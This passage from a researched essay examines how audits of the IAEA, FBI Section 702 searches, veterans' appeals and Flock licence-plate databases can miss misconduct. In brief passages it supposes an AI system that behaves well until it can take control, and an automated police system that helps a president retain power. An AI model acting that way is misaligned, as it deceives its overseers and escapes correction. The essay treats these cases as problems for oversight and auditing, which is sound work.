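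If the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activity in a state that has accepted the extra agreement, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. After drawing this conclusion, which it first did in 1999, the agency can reduce its checks on declared material at some sites. The conclusion depends on judgment. It has no detection probability like the 90 per cent for a sample of containers, because nobody has a list of secret sites to sample.

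Without the wider search, the agency can draw conclusions only about the items on the list. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported the agency's conclusion that nuclear material and other items under inspection in India, Israel and Pakistan had "remained in peaceful activities". India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and most experts believe Israel has them too. The conclusion could still be correct, because the three countries' agreements cover only specified items.

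Enforcement agencies can also leave things off the list, as the FBI did with some of its searches of intercepted messages. An auditor can look for such gaps by starting from outside records. She could choose 500 people at random from jail records, or 500 frozen accounts from bank records, and check that the agency's log contains a decision for each one. This would expose secret arrests, as a uranium particle exposes a secret workshop, but not secret surveillance, which may leave no trace outside the agency.

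### Acts that have not yet had an occasion

The rule of three also applies to disasters. If catastrophes happen at random and a system has operated for one year without one, the record rules out only average rates above about three a year. After thirty years without one, it rules out rates above about one every ten years. To show from the record alone that catastrophes happen less than once in a thousand years on average, an agency would need about 3,000 years without one.

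Even this assumes that the catastrophe could have happened at any time. Suppose the worry is that an automated police system would help a president stay in office after losing an election. The system faces that choice only when a president loses and refuses to leave. It might make ten million decisions a day for twenty years without facing it, and none of those decisions would count as a trial. With no trials, the rule of three gives no limit on the failure rate. If ten such crises occurred and the system behaved properly in each, the record would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

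Anyone who planned to misuse the system in a crisis would have good reason to behave well until then, so good conduct on ordinary days is weak evidence that a person has no such plan. The same would be true of an AI system that behaved differently once it had the chance to take control.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends estimating the chance of an event that has never happened from all the available information, not from the zero alone. It warns that different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can give conflicting answers. After ten crises without a failure, for example, one standard assumption gives an 8 per cent chance of failure in the next crisis, and another gives 4.5 per cent. With no crises on record, both give 50 per cent, because each assumes that at the start. Drills, near misses and the behaviour of human police forces under similar orders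 would be better evidence, though none is close to a real trial.

To decide what inspectors should check, IAEA analysts work out the technically plausible routes by which a state could acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material. One route is to remove spent fuel from a declared store, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The analysts don't judge whether the government intends to follow any of these routes, and they don't use a state's clean record to estimate how likely it is to build a bomb.

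In the same way, auditors could map the routes by which someone might seize power through an enforcement system. A route might start with a change to the software's instructions, continue with new names on a watchlist and end with the removal of the officers who can refuse an order. Even if the country has never had a coup, officials edit instructions and watchlists every week, so auditors would have many real changes to examine.

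## File review: FBI searches of intercepted messages and veterans' appeals

Somebody who knows the law has to read the file to judge whether an official had good enough grounds for a decision. In a file review, lawyers or auditors read a set of decisions and mark each one right or wrong, and the agency reports the share that were right. The FBI's searches of intercepted messages are judged this way. The rulings of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides American veterans' benefit claims, were also judged this way for nearly fifteen years.

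### The rules for searching for an American

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and texts of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies may not target Americans, including permanent residents. But when a foreign target writes to an American, the American's side of the exchange goes into the same database.

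An FBI agent can then type in an American's name, phone number or email address and read whatever comes up. The law calls this a query. The Justice Department's internal watchdog sets out the rules in DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Each search has to meet a legal test called the query standard, which has three parts:

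- The agent must be trying to find foreign intelligence, which is information about threats to national security or about foreign affairs.
- The agent must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find some.
- The search must be narrow enough not to bring up other material unnecessarily.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the FBI's procedures every year. In 2018 it found that agents had broken the rules so often that the procedures, as the FBI carried them out, violated the Fourth Amendment.

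Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must now approve each search for an American in advance, and the FBI has so far let only lawyers give this approval. The agent must also write down the facts that justify the search. If the search concerns an elected official, a candidate, a political organisation or a journalist, the FBI's deputy director must approve it personally.

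Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division then review every search that the FBI has labelled as a search for an American, and report violations to the court and to Congress. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing reviews the same searches. Because they check every labelled search, the reviewers avoid the sample-size limits that nuclear inspectors face. But the division's lawyers cannot log in to the FBI's systems, so they work from logs that the FBI sends them each week and ask agents for more information when they need it.

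### Counting the searches

The FBI made up to 3.4 million searches for Americans in 2021, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* describes a court opinion from April 2022, unsealed a year later, that reported more than 278,000 improper searches. Agents had searched for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The 278,000 and the 3.4 million are from separate counts, so dividing one by the other would not give an error rate.

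The government had been counting every search, but it later began counting repeated searches for the same term only once.

| Year (December to November) | Every search | Repeated terms counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

The number of FBI searches fell by 52 per cent from 2022 to 2023, when counted by the same method in both years. Comparing the 200,000 for 2022 with the 57,094 for 2023 gives a fall of more than 70 per cent, but those two figures were counted differently.

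The much larger fall between 2021 and 2022 was real, and most of it probably came from a change to a default setting. Until 2021 the FBI's software included the intercepted messages in every search unless the agent opted out, and some agents did not know this. After the change, agents had to opt in. The 2021 total was also unusually high because agents investigating foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure had run many batch jobs, in which one action searches for a long list of names or numbers.

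### Five compliance rates

The FBI's compliance rates do not all measure the same thing, though officials and critics often cite them as a single series that rises towards 100 per cent.

| Searches reviewed | Reviewer | What a search had to satisfy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,159, from April 2020 to March 2021 | FBI auditors | The query standard | 82% |
| 558, from July 2021 to March 2022 | FBI auditors | The query standard | 96% |
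| 9,089, from April 2024 to April 2025 | Justice Department lawyers | The query standard | 99.3% |
| The same 9,089 | Justice Department lawyers | The query standard and all other search rules | 98.6% |
| Searches since the 2024 reforms, published March 2026 | Justice Department lawyers | Not specified | 98.9% |

The first two rates come from samples that included searches for both Americans and foreigners, in messages collected under both Section 702 and individual court orders. The next two cover only searches for Americans under Section 702. The last, from the government fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), covers only searches that the FBI had identified as searches for Americans.

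Some of the rise from 82 to 96 per cent may reflect changes in the auditors. Justice Department lawyers told the inspector general's staff that the FBI's auditors understood the query standard better by the second audit. But in the lawyers' own reviews, the share of searches that failed the standard also fell, from 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and under 1 per cent in the year after the 2024 reforms.

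FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the searches were "over 99 percent compliant", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* Of the 9,089 searches in the inspector general's report, more than 99 percent met the query standard, but the share falls below that level if compliance also includes getting the required approval.

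The inspector general's staff relied on Justice Department lawyers' decisions about which searches broke the rules and did not check any searches themselves, so the 98.6 per cent they reported is the department's own figure.

### What one error weighs

The lawyers found 127 violations among the 9,089 searches.

| What went wrong | Searches |
|---|---|
| The agent mistyped the search term | 37 |
| The agent left out a limit, such as a type of case, or searched too broadly | 13 |
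| The agent did not have enough facts to justify the search | 18 |
| No lawyer had approved the search | 49 |
| The written justification was inadequate | 3 |
| The agent searched for members of the media without the deputy director's approval | 7 |

A mistyped phone number and a search for a journalist without the proper approval each lower the compliance rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If the 37 typing errors had been 37 baseless searches for senators, the rate would still have been 98.6 per cent. The lawyers reported separately on the 1,075 searches that agents had labelled as sensitive, and found that all met the query standard. But an agency that publishes only the overall rate does not separate minor errors from serious violations, the distinction that matters most to the public.

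A single batch job can change the compliance rate greatly. If an agent had run one more improper search for 19,000 campaign donors during the year, the rate would have dropped from 98.6 to 32 per cent. If that batch had been lawful, the rate would have risen to 99.5 per cent, although the 127 violations would still have happened. If the lawyers had counted each batch as one decision, the improper batch would have left the rate at 98.6 per cent.

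Each way of counting is valid. Counting names shows how many people the FBI searched for, while counting batches shows how often agents made a bad decision. The FBI has required a lawyer to approve every batch since September 2023. Reviewers have found only two searches in batches since then that failed the query standard, compared with tens of thousands between 2019 and 2021.

The rate also leaves out searches that agents should have made but didn't. Several FBI and Justice Department employees worried that the steep fall in searches meant agents were missing threats. Some agents reportedly called the penalties for improper searches "FISA jail", though nobody who ran searches told the inspector general's staff that they were personally reluctant to run them. Agents can avoid breaking the search rules by not searching, so the compliance rate can improve while the FBI gets worse at its job.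 No audit has measured whether this happened.

### A filter that nobody counted as a search

The FBI's main database for intercepted messages had an "advanced filter" that let an agent choose a foreign target's phone number or email address, see who had been in contact with it, pick one of those people and read that person's messages with the target. If the agent picked an American, this was in effect a search for an American. But the FBI did not treat the filter as a search, so the software did not require a lawyer's approval or a written justification, and it did not record the filter's use.

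The Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024. They sometimes watch agents use the database during office visits and training, and have occasionally noticed features that broke the rules. They could not have found this one from the logs. They told the court promptly and, after several months' consideration, concluded that using the filter counted as a search. The FBI disabled it in early 2025 and switched it back on later that year, after changing the software to record each use as a search and prompt agents with the usual questions.

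Without records, the lawyers could not check past uses of the filter. They reasoned that most of these searches probably met the query standard, because filtering always narrows the original search. This is plausible but not certain, since an agent with good reason to read a foreign official's messages might have no good reason to pick out those of one American student who had written to him.

The effect on the compliance rate is unknown but could be large. If agents had used the filter just 1,000 times to look at Americans without the required approval in the year after the 2024 reforms, the rate would have been 89 per cent instead of 98.6. Just Security points out that the published totals for 2024 and 2025 are also too low, because agents were still using the unrecorded filter in both reporting years.

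Reviewers could not have found these searches by taking a bigger sample. They were already checking every search on the list.

The lawyers did check for mislabelled searches. They sampled about 11,200 that the FBI had labelled as searches for foreigners and found that 66, or 0.6 per cent, were really for Americans. One agent following outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. In an earlier case, an agent had deliberately labelled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner, to see the results without writing a justification. Sampling the list of searches for foreigners can expose this kind of evasion, but filter searches were on neither that list nor the list of searches for Americans.

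### The secret ruling of March 2026

The FBI may not have been the only agency with such a tool. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved the collection program for another year but objected to some of the tools analysts use. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, describes filtering systems that narrow search results to the messages of particular people in contact with foreigners. The ruling barred the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency from using them this way, and the Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

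The opinion is still classified, so it is unclear whether the judge objected to the FBI's repaired filter, to other tools, or to both. The legal deadline for declassifying it was 13 September, but the government had not released it by mid-November, according to *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026). Congress has therefore been debating the law while the public cannot read the court's latest criticism of how agencies use it.

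CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) describes a vote in which seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension of Section 702. The law expired a week later, on 12 June, but collection continues because the court's approval runs until March 2027. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director wanted Congress to renew the law before a Democratic majority takes over in January. Some senators hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

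A bill the House passed in April would require the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. That would add a third set of reviewers, but they would probably start from the same FBI records.

### Two readings of the same record

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI no longer appears to be making widespread improper searches for Americans. Most of the remaining violations were slips such as typing errors, whereas in earlier years many agents had misunderstood the standard. The office cautioned that it had examined only one year and could not say the problems were entirely in the past. It wanted the Justice Department's lawyers to keep reviewing every search even after their legal duty to do so ended in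 April 2026.

Critics, including the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute in New York, think the FBI should need a warrant or a similar court order to read Americans' messages. Just Security sets out their case. Nobody knows how many searches the FBI made in 2024 and 2025 or how many were lawful, because the filter searches were not counted, approved or audited. Other unrecorded tools may exist. Even a perfect compliance rate would not answer the constitutional objection that a judge, rather than the FBI itself, should approve the searches.

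They add that the fall in searches has made warrants more practical. The FBI could first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, and apply for a warrant only if so. According to government statistics, this would cut applications by 62 to 98 per cent. With 7,413 searches, that leaves about 150 to 2,800 applications a year.

The critics say searches have fallen 97.5 per cent, from more than 200,000 a year when the government argued that warrants would overwhelm the courts to a few thousand today. The two totals use different counting methods. By the newer method, searches fell 94 per cent from 2022 to 2025, still enough to support the critics' argument.

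The evidence supports the inspector general on the searches that the FBI recorded. Two sets of reviewers found fewer violations, and the changes to the software explain why. But the evidence supports the critics on the total, because nobody can calculate a compliance rate for searches that left no record. A warrant rule would have a judge apply the standard, but it would not have caught the filter, because agents who don't think they are making a search won't apply for a warrant.

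A warrant would leave better evidence for later audits, however. Locke Step compares the FBI's searches with its applications to a judge, under a different part of the same law, to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. An inspector general later found seventeen serious errors and omissions in those applications. He could find them because agents had sworn to a detailed account that he could check against the FBI's files. For an ordinary search, the reviewer has mainly the agent's short explanation, much as the judge in *Floyd* had mainly the officers' stop forms.

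Outsiders have little chance to check either reading. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) reports that the status of the independent federal board that reviews surveillance for its effect on privacy is uncertain, pending a lawsuit over the dismissal of its Democratic members. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, sued in 2024 for records of violations. The FBI has identified 39,650 pages that may be relevant, and planned to release the first 128 in August 2026.

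### Veterans' appeals and a review that changed nothing

The FBI reviews show how hard it is to judge a review from its own results. If violations fall, the review may have worked, or the agency may have changed its software, definitions or record-keeping at the same time. The Board of Veterans' Appeals accidentally ran a much cleaner test.

For nearly fifteen years, the Board sent a random sample of about 5 per cent of its judges' draft decisions to a team of lawyers for quality review. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the decision before the Board issued it. The program's official goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that a court later overturned. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases to find out whether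 the program had worked.

Because cases were chosen for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed ones should have been alike on average in their difficulty, their judges and the veterans' circumstances. Any later difference between the groups would have come from the review. If the lawyers were catching serious mistakes, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court should have found fault with fewer of them.

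The researchers found no appreciable effect on either, and the study was large enough for that to be informative. If veterans appealed against 8 per cent of unreviewed decisions, about 30,000 reviewed cases would have given the researchers a four in five chance of detecting a fall to about 7.5 per cent among reviewed ones.

Every judge knew that any draft might go to the reviewers, and may have taken more care with all of them. The comparison could not detect this benefit because it would have improved both groups equally. But extra care would not explain why the memos themselves made so little difference.

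Ho and colleagues found a likely explanation in the Board's internal records. The Board measured its own performance by its accuracy rate, the share of reviewed decisions without a recorded error, so each error the reviewers recorded made the Board look worse. The reviewers recorded only clear errors and passed decisions whose faults were open to argument. Reported accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. The researchers concluded that the program probably failed by design, because maintaining a high accuracy rate conflicted with correcting errors.

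The court that hears appeals from the Board was much stricter, and sent back at least part of most cases it decided. It often did so because the Board had not explained its reasons properly. A reviewer can easily call that fault debatable, but it is serious for veterans, who will struggle to contest a decision if they don't know why their claim failed.

The court's results set an upper limit on the Board's accuracy by the court's standard. Suppose the Board decides 1,000 cases, veterans appeal against 100, and the court sends back 70 because of errors. The Board's accuracy is then at most 93 per cent, and lower if any of the 900 decisions that veterans did not appeal against contain errors. The results do not show that most of the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans tend to appeal against the weaker ones.

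In the natural experiment, the researchers did not have to decide what counted as an error, because they measured what veterans and the court did afterwards. An agency can run the same test on any review program with an outside result to measure, by choosing cases at random and following them. FBI searches rarely have such a result, because an American whose messages an agent has read usually never finds out and so cannot appeal.

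### Who defines an error and who draws up the list

The Board decided for itself how serious a mistake had to be to count as an error. The FBI had less freedom because a court could overrule it, but for years its agents and the Justice Department's lawyers disagreed about what the query standard meant. In 2021 the court called the FBI's interpretation "unreasonably lenient". Under that interpretation, many of the searches the lawyers reported as violations would have been correct.

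A rule change can also raise a compliance rate without any change in behaviour. In one set of reviews, lawyers checked 10,667 searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for foreigners and found 149 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. One agent committed 43 of the violations by searching for junk email to mark it as reviewed, which broke the rules because the searches were not for foreign intelligence. In September 2024 the court approved new rules that allow such searches. Under those rules, the compliance rate for the same set of searches would have been 99.0 per cent.

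The new rule is sensible, since clearing out junk email harms nobody. But an agency that changes a definition should recalculate its earlier figures under the new one, so that readers can tell whether conduct improved or the rules just got easier. The intelligence agencies did this when they changed how they counted searches.

Auditors also need to check whether the list of cases is complete. The FBI records the requests for sensitive searches that its deputy director approves, but not those he rejects. A former deputy director said he had refused several, and another witness remembered two or three. Without a record of refusals, nobody can tell whether the deputy director's review stops bad requests or lets nearly all requests through. The inspector general recommended recording every request and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI declined, saying that this would not improve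 anyone's privacy.

A better list would come from the database. If the software recorded every message it displayed to an agent, an auditor could take the messages of Americans that agents had opened and try to trace each one back to an approved search. The filter would have shown up quickly as a large number of opened messages with no search behind them, and so would a tool that nobody had thought to classify.

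What counts as a search matters more when software reads the messages. An AI system that monitors messages for an enforcement agency might sort a million of them, summarise some, compare a few people with a description of a suspect and recommend one for investigation. If the agency logged only the recommendation as its decision, the audit would miss the people whom the system examined and passed over, and anyone whose summary an official read without opening a case. Before an audit begins, someone outside the agency would have to decide which of these steps count as searches and check that the software records them.

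## Licence-plate databases and the officers who misuse them

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells automatic licence-plate readers to American police forces, logs every search that an officer makes in its database. This gives an auditor a list of searches to check, which was missing for the FBI's filter. Officers have still used the system to track wives, former girlfriends and strangers for months at a time, often because nobody was reading the log.

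### What the cameras and the log record

Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles from poles beside public roads. Software reads each plate and records features such as make, colour or bumper stickers. A Washington Post investigation from August 2026, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, reported more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities. They make 20 billion scans a month, about 60 for every person in the United States.

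An officer with a login can look up a plate number and see where and when cameras recorded the car, without a warrant. The head of each agency decides who gets a login, and agencies can give one another access to their cameras. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share the data, according to CBS News' *Flock Safety laying off more than a quarter of staff*. Officers can also put a plate on a hot list and get an alert whenever a camera records the car.

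Flock Safety's search log is permanent and shows who searched, for what, when and why, according to the company's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026). Officers enter the reason themselves, and almost any entry has been accepted. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of the 230,000 searches that police in Norfolk, Virginia, ran over two years, and that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". The database is published by the Institute for Justice, a civil-liberties law firm that is suing the city over its cameras.

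### Counting the known cases

Published counts of misuse range from 15 to nearly 300, mainly because they cover different things and were made at different times. Hurd's *Cops Are Already Using License Plate Readers to Stalk People* (2026) gives Flock's own figure. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) has 90 entries, and Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce* gives the Institute's latest count. Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026) gives the Post's later total.

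| Who counted | When | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | June 2026 | 15 | Incidents of police abuse of its system that it knew about |
| The Washington Post | August 2026 | At least 50 | Officers charged or accused over any brand of plate reader (46 cases involved Flock) |
| The Washington Post | September 2026 | At least 100 | Police department employees charged or accused |
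| Institute for Justice | November 2026 | 90 | Cases of tracking partners, romantic rivals or relatives |
| Institute for Justice | December 2026 | Nearly 300 | All misuse, plus wrongful stops after camera or police errors |

Flock called abuse rare because 140,000 people use its system each month. Fifteen incidents would be about one for every 9,300 users, but that counts only the misuse somebody had found, and the counts rose quickly once agencies started to look. In April 2026 Flock released a tool called Audit Assistance, which scans the log for suspicious searches. Croft (2026) reported in *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* that by August allegations in Georgia were mounting as agencies audited their systems. The jump from 15 to 100 in three months probably owes more to extra checking and wider counting than to a sudden rise in abuse.

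### Three officers and their searches

Michael Steffman was the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta. After he and Marci Bakely broke up in late 2023, he kept texting her about where she had been. In July 2024 he told her that he had used a "Flock camera" and promised not to look again. The logs attribute to him about 600 searches for her plate and her teenage daughter's over about 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. Published accounts include the times of his searches but not the reasons he entered for them.

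Bakely asked for a restraining order in August 2025. The judge refused because Bakely had no evidence for her allegation, although the evidence was in a police log that she could not see. The judge suggested that she complain to the sheriff's office, which passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, and agents arrested Steffman that November. He died in April 2026, before a trial, so no court tested the accusations. Bakely learned from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs released under public-records laws, how often he had searched.

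Prosecutors say a Milwaukee officer searched a licence-plate database 179 times in two months for a woman he was dating and her former partner. He typed "investigation" as the reason every time, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed*. That word would not have stood out, because Milwaukee officers used it more than 1,000 times in 2025. The case came to light when one of the two victims checked a plate number on Have I Been Flocked.

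An officer in Joplin, Missouri, made 542 searches over ten months to follow his wife's car and a second vehicle, and labelled the searches as tests. A local group that opposes the cameras, DeFlock Joplin, worked out the pattern from the same website and told the police. The department opened an internal investigation in December 2025, and the officer no longer works there.

### Why the rate per search stays tiny

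Six hundred searches would barely show in the statistics of a large force. Police in San Jose, California, searched their plate database about 15,000 times a day in the second half of 2025. If an officer there had done what Steffman was accused of, those searches would have made up about one in every 10,000 over the 13 months.

The national rate would also be small even if abuse were fairly common. Flock says only that its users access the system millions of times a month. If they make 5 million searches a month, and 1,000 officers who are stalking somebody each make 600 improper searches a year, then 600,000 of the year's 60 million searches, or 1 per cent, would be improper. Flock could then report that 99 per cent of searches were proper, much as the FBI did with its own searches.

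Atlanta's police department audited 115,578 searches made since the start of 2026 and flagged 0.07 per cent, or about 79, for further review, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026). That percentage would be the same whether 79 officers each made one careless search or one officer looked up the same woman 79 times.

A random sample of searches is also a poor way to find a stalker. Even if the sample included one of the Milwaukee officer's searches, a reviewer would see a plate number and the word "investigation", which looks like ordinary police work unless the reviewer also sees the 178 others.

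### Reading the log by user and by target

Before reading individual log entries, an auditor can count how many times each officer searched for each plate, and on how many different days. A detective may look up a suspect's car several times in a week, but few investigations require one officer to search for one car hundreds of times over a year, often in the middle of the night. The officers in Braselton, Milwaukee and Joplin would all have been near the top of a list ranked by these counts, whatever reasons they had typed for their searches.

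An audit that only counted searches for each plate would mislead. On 1 July 2025, Norfolk officers made nearly 900 searches for a single Mercedes, more than Steffman's total, according to WVTF's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7* (2026). The driver had struck an officer while fleeing, and several officers were looking for the car. They typed many different reasons for the same chase, including "123" and "stolen". An auditor could distinguish this from stalking because many people searched within a short time.

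Two earlier cases from Minnesota show why an auditor also needs to look at users and targets separately. Both involved the state's driver's licence database, which includes photographs and home addresses. Anne Rasmusson, a former police officer, discovered that 104 officers from 18 agencies had looked up her record about 425 times, an average of about four searches each, so no single officer would have stood out. In the other case, an employee of the state's natural resources department viewed the records of about 5,000 people, most of them women, some 19,000 times.

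| Pattern | Example | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one target | Braselton: about 600 searches for two plates | Searches by each user for each plate |
| Many users, one target | Minnesota: 104 officers, one woman | Number of users, and span of time, for each person searched |
| One user, many targets | Minnesota: one employee, about 5,000 people | Each user's searches compared with those of colleagues |

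Minnesota's Legislative Auditor, which reports to the state legislature rather than the police, ran pattern checks across the whole database. In February 2013 it estimated that more than half of the law-enforcement users may have made improper searches in a single year. It looked, among other signs, for officers who searched for people with their own surname. Such a match justifies further questions but doesn't prove abuse, because Johnson, for example, is a common name in Minnesota, and an officer named Johnson will sometimes have a good reason to look up another Johnson.

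Flock's Audit Assistance performs a similar check, flagging users who repeatedly search for the same vehicle or who search when off duty. Flock Safety's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026) announced that an audit had led to the arrest of five officers in Albany. Kantra's *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (2026) reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with exposing three deputies.

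However, Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that nobody has independently evaluated the tool. Its successes don't reveal how many abusers it misses. An evaluator could find out by planting invented stalking patterns in a copy of the log, some with hundreds of searches and some with only a few, and counting how many the tool flags.

An officer can avoid the check in at least two ways. One is to use a hot list. In February 2026 a deputy in the Florida Keys, using a different company's system, entered the plate of a woman he had met while guarding the set of a television show. Sixteen days later he received an alert with her location, chased her car and pulled her over. He needed to enter the plate only once, so there was no series of searches to find.

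People can also search under somebody else's login. An auditor can then see from the log which account searched for a plate, but not who was using it. Prosecutors in Indianapolis accuse one officer of using another officer's account to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Savannah, Georgia, an officer lent her account to her husband, an immigration agent, and auditors found 983 searches for 97 plates, according to IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*. He said that every person he looked up was a target of his agency.

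### Who found the misuse

The Institute for Justice's list of 90 stalking cases has no separate field for how each case was discovered, but for 18 of them the entry or the accompanying article makes this reasonably clear.

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 6 | Little Rock: 28 searches for an ex-girlfriend in ten days |
| Journalist | 5 | Pinellas County, Florida: reporters noticed odd patterns in the log |
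| Victim's complaint or court petition | 4 | Revere, Massachusetts: a former girlfriend complained to the police |
| Victim checked a public log site | 2 | Stow, Massachusetts: the woman had changed her identity to escape |
| Another agency | 1 | Dallas, Georgia: the state's Bureau of Investigation |
| Not stated, or unclear | 72 | |

Victims and journalists brought 11 of the 18 cases to light. The sample is small and probably not typical, since reporters are more likely to mention how a case was discovered when they found it themselves. The Institute says that police investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases and most emerged after victims complained.

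That may be changing. Five of the six cases in which the victim was the source are dated before 2026, while four of the six internal audits are dated May 2026 or later, after Flock released its tool. Some of the unclear entries can be filled in from other reports, and adding the three Bibb County deputies would bring the internal audits to nine.

Police often audited officers only after someone outside the department complained or requested records. The department in Katy, Texas, admitted it had no record of any audit of one officer before his ex-wife complained in October 2025, according to Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight*. Prosecutors say he had tracked her from November 2024 to April 2025. Supervisors found the misuse once they examined his search history. In Bloomingdale, Illinois, police audited their officers days after a television station requested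 records, and the director of public safety said he was surprised by what they found, according to HeadTopics' *Bloomingdale officer indicted for misusing Flock*.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had found similar abuse by its own staff. In September 2013 its inspector general, George Ellard, sent Senator Charles Grassley a list of twelve cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused its systems, often to spy on a partner. Several employees had confessed, some during or shortly before a routine polygraph test, which most police officers never face once they have been hired.

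In one NSA case, an employee listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years, until one of them told another government employee that she suspected it. In another, a member of the military searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and a review of the logs caught him four days later.

The NSA's twelve cases in a decade and Minnesota's "more than half" of users in a year cannot both describe how often people abuse databases. Ellard listed proven, deliberate abuses. Minnesota's auditor counted users whose searches looked suspicious, some of whom will have been innocent. Like the NSA's figure, Flock's 15 incidents leave out abuse that nobody had noticed.

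### When the abuser controls the audit

Five of the 90 people on the Institute's list were police chiefs or sheriffs. People can report an officer to a supervisor, but as Bakely asked the Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief allegedly searched for his ex-wife and told other officers to track her. Orders like that spread the searches over several accounts, so checking each user's searches might miss them, but checking the searches for each plate would still work.

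Flock sends its warnings to the police agency's own administrator. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, announced that by the end of 2026 Flock would require all police customers to use Audit Assistance and to enter a case code for each search. Flock will also suspend a user whose activity looks abnormal until the administrator has reviewed it. These measures should catch many ordinary officers who misuse the system. They may work less well against a police chief, who could clear warnings about himself if he were the administrator and would otherwise be the administrator's boss.

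An investigator may have misconduct of their own to hide. Milwaukee police assigned an internal-affairs detective to the case of the officer with the 179 searches, and prosecutors later charged the detective with misusing Flock himself.

In principle, Flock could act against an agency that tolerates abuse, but its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in October 2026 that it had never dropped a police customer for that reason (Constantin 2026, *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*). Finding out who has misused a police account is also of limited use if the law does not punish the misuse. Idaho's attorney general declined to prosecute a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car hundreds of times. The sheriff said he had been testing the system's reliability, and misusing a plate reader is not in itself a crime in Idaho.

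An audit is more likely to catch a chief if the warnings also go to someone the chief cannot dismiss. Illinois's Secretary of State already helps towns audit their use of Flock. Public logs are another check, and they exposed the officers in Milwaukee and Joplin. In Braselton, Steffman told Bakely that he had used Flock, and the logs later showed her how often. But Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* warns that it is much easier to explain a pattern after an arrest than to identify misconduct as it happens. Publishing full logs could also alert suspects that the police are looking for them, though delaying publication by several months would mostly prevent this.

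Some abuse serves an agency's purposes rather than an officer's private ones. The Institute's database includes an allegation that police in Lenexa, Kansas, tracked a writer who had criticised them in a column. The digital-rights group EFF studied ten months of nationwide searches and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests. An internal audit that checks whether officers were on duty and following orders would not flag such searches.

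### Giving an AI system the order

An officer who uses a licence-plate database to stalk someone usually leaves his account name in the log with each search. A police chief with an AI system could tell it once to report whenever a certain journalist meets a city employee. If the log recorded only searches, the software would appear as the user, and it might make millions of legitimate searches a day. If the system already followed every car, watching the journalist's more closely might require no extra search.

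To find this kind of abuse, an auditor would need a record of the instructions people gave the system and of what it told them. The auditor could then run the checks described above on the instructions and list everyone an official had asked about by name, and how often, even if the official had never opened the plate database.

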